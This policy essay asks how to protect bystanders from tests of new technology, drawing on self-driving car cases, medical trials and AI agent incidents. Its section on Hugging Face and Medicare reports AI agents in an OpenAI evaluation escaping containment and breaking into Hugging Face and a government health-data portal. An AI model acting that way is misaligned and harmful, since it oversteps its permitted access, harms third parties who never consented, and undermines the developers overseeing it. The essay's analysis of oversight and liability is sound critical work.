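On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Unlike Vasquez, Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test.

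The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests, and it listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a factor. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice that the other wasn't watching the road.

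Arizona's governor, who had welcomed Uber's cars in 2016, suspended its tests. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which sold its self-driving division the following year. Vasquez, who had the least control over how Uber ran the tests, was the only person convicted of a crime, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023 and receiving three years' probation.

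A more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, so the choice of tester mattered somewhat. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, so a company that relies on one bored employee to protect the public has chosen a weak safeguard.

### Tesla's driving score

Tesla tried to choose safer drivers to test its "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers, brakes and turns on ordinary streets but requires the driver to supervise it. In September 2021 Tesla let owners who had bought the software apply to test an early version, and scored their driving on measures such as hard braking and following too closely. In October it gave that version to roughly 1,000 owners with a perfect score of 100, and then to owners with lower scores.

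A driving score is a much better criterion than the price of a subscription, because careful drivers are less likely to hurt other people. But Tesla's score measured how well owners drove, not how well they supervised software, which was the skill Vasquez's job had required. Owners also knew that Tesla was scoring them, so they had a reason to drive unusually gently until they got access.

Later that October, Tesla withdrew a new version within days because it caused false collision warnings and sometimes unexpected braking. It then recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Staging worked well here, because a small release exposed a fault that Tesla could correct remotely. But the drivers behind those cars had shared the risk of sudden braking without knowing about the test.

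Tesla dropped the score requirement in November 2022 and offered the software to every buyer in North America. Three months later it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could, for example, drive straight from a turn-only lane. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025 after reports that cars ran red lights and broke other traffic laws.

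Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the software is more dangerous than a human driver, since human drivers run red lights too. Regulators would need to compare crashes per mile on similar roads. But the sequence of events shows that a selection rule does little to protect bystanders once the company abandons it. The careful drivers chosen in 2021 tested the software for a year, and then ordinary drivers began using it around everybody else on the road.

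### Hugging Face and Medicare

In the driving cases, at least someone in the car had agreed to the test. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Neither Hugging Face nor its users had any part in the evaluation. OpenAI had no early users to choose, so more careful selection would have made no difference.

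A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, the government was planning stricter rules for AI.

The French medicines agency learned that the first volunteer in Rennes had gone into hospital four days after it happened, while the Australian government heard about the breach after at least two months. How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on when it discovered the breach, but neither possibility is reassuring. If OpenAI knew in June, it failed to tell the portal's owner all summer, and if it found out only in September, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system for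 months.

### Protections that don't depend on the user

The HIV trials that OHRP describes are a good test of how far careful, consenting subjects can protect others. Researchers test a possible cure by asking patients to stop taking the drugs that suppress the virus. One Thai research centre excludes people with risky sexual behaviour, counsels the rest at every visit, and offers their partners preventive medicine or a referral for it. But a researcher at the workshop knew of two subjects who had infected regular partners, although the researchers had already counselled those partners.

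That record is probably better than it would have been without screening. Screening AI users can also help by keeping out people who intend to misuse a system. But a user's consent covers only the user's own risk, and a careful user can't prevent a failure that nobody understands yet, so most of the protection for bystanders has to come from something other than screening and consent.

Containment is the most useful, because it protects even people whom nobody could have identified. The developer of an agent could let it act only on practice systems, or on real ones whose owners have agreed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason to have outsiders check the barriers too. Containment has to end eventually, though. The polio volunteers had to go home, and a test track gives a self-driving car little experience of pedestrians. The Antwerp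 researchers kept collecting samples until the volunteers stopped shedding virus, and a developer that releases an agent should similarly keep watching what it does to other people.

Bystanders also need notice, both before they encounter a new system and after an incident. If test cars carry clear markings, a pedestrian can at least wait for them to pass. If agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, the owners can refuse them. This is Shah's point about unusual risks, and it will matter less as people get used to the technology. After an incident, the developer should tell the people affected before finishing its investigation, because they may need to change passwords or warn their own customers. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June. Publishing cases helps other developers but is too slow to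 help victims.

Some bystanders will be harmed anyway. American vaccine law already compensates people in a similar position without making them prove that anyone was negligent. A person who caught polio from somebody who had taken the oral vaccine can claim, and *42 CFR 102*, the federal rule on smallpox vaccine injuries, also covers people who accidentally catch the vaccine's virus. Congress created these schemes for vaccines in public use, not for trials, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an experiment. If society wants the benefits of a new AI agent, it shouldn't leave a bystander whose account the agent emptied to bear the loss. Claimants would still have to show that the agent caused the harm, so a fund would work only if developers had to hand over their logs.

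Public approval is the hardest to get right. Arizona's elected governor had approved of Uber's tests, but his approval did not protect Herzberg because the state barely examined the tests. Approval protects bystanders only if the officials who give it know what the company is testing, can impose conditions, and will stop the test if the company breaks those conditions.

### The reply from liability law

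A sceptic could reply that ordinary law already provides most of the protection bystanders need. Anyone harmed by a developer's carelessness can sue, whether or not they took part in a test. Developers know this and take care in advance, so nobody has to list possible bystanders or set up a new committee.

Fernandez Lynch took this idea seriously at the workshop. Negligence law allows people to put others at risk without consent as long as they behave reasonably. What counts as reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether a safer alternative exists, and whether the people at risk could protect themselves. She said the choice between this standard and the stricter one for research depends on whether research risks are special. If they aren't, a company that tests a car should face the same rule as a company that drives lorries.

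California's case against OpenAI will test the reply. The state sued on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Negligence law mostly holds people responsible for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A state can also sue when each victim has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The allegations are still unproven, and any penalties would normally go to the state, not to the platform's users.

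Courts can hold a developer liable even when the user was also at fault. In April 2019 a driver using Tesla's older Autopilot system dropped his phone and looked down for it. His car hit a parked vehicle in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. That is enough to change how a company behaves, but the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had put its newer software on public roads in the meantime. Herzberg's family got a settlement much faster, but it was private, so other companies can't learn from it what the developer should have done.

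Liability also fails when victims don't know that anything has happened. The Australian government couldn't have sued over the Medicare breach in July because it hadn't heard of it. Liability can also encourage secrecy, since each incident a developer publishes makes the next one easier to call foreseeable. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, so that honest companies aren't at a disadvantage. Negligence law also gives nothing to a bystander if the developer who harmed them took reasonable care.

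So liability seems necessary but not sufficient. It works best for punishing a careless developer after a serious, visible injury, and much less well for small losses, hidden breaches and accidents that were nobody's fault, which may well be the most common kinds of harm from agents.

### How to compare the two regimes

Self-driving cars offer the best chance to check whether advance approval protects bystanders better than lawsuits do. California requires a company to get a permit before it tests such cars, to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and to report collisions within ten days. Arizona has required much less. Since 2021 the federal regulator has collected reports of serious crashes from every state. Researchers could compare how many people outside the cars are injured per million miles in each state, using companies that operate in both and adjusting for traffic, weather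 and road type. If California's bystanders were no safer, the case for permits would be much weaker.

Nobody can make that comparison for AI agents yet. It would require a public register with four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer noticed, when the developer told the people affected, and when they received any compensation. If Australia adopts stricter rules and other countries rely on their courts, a few years of such records would show where victims heard sooner and where more of them received compensation. The number of incidents would be harder to interpret, because a country that requires reports will seem to have more incidents.

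The California case could provide some evidence of liability's effects before it ends. If other developers isolate their test agents better because they fear a similar suit, liability is preventing harm and not just compensating for it. If they mostly respond by publishing fewer incident reports, bystanders would be better off with a regulator that can demand the records.
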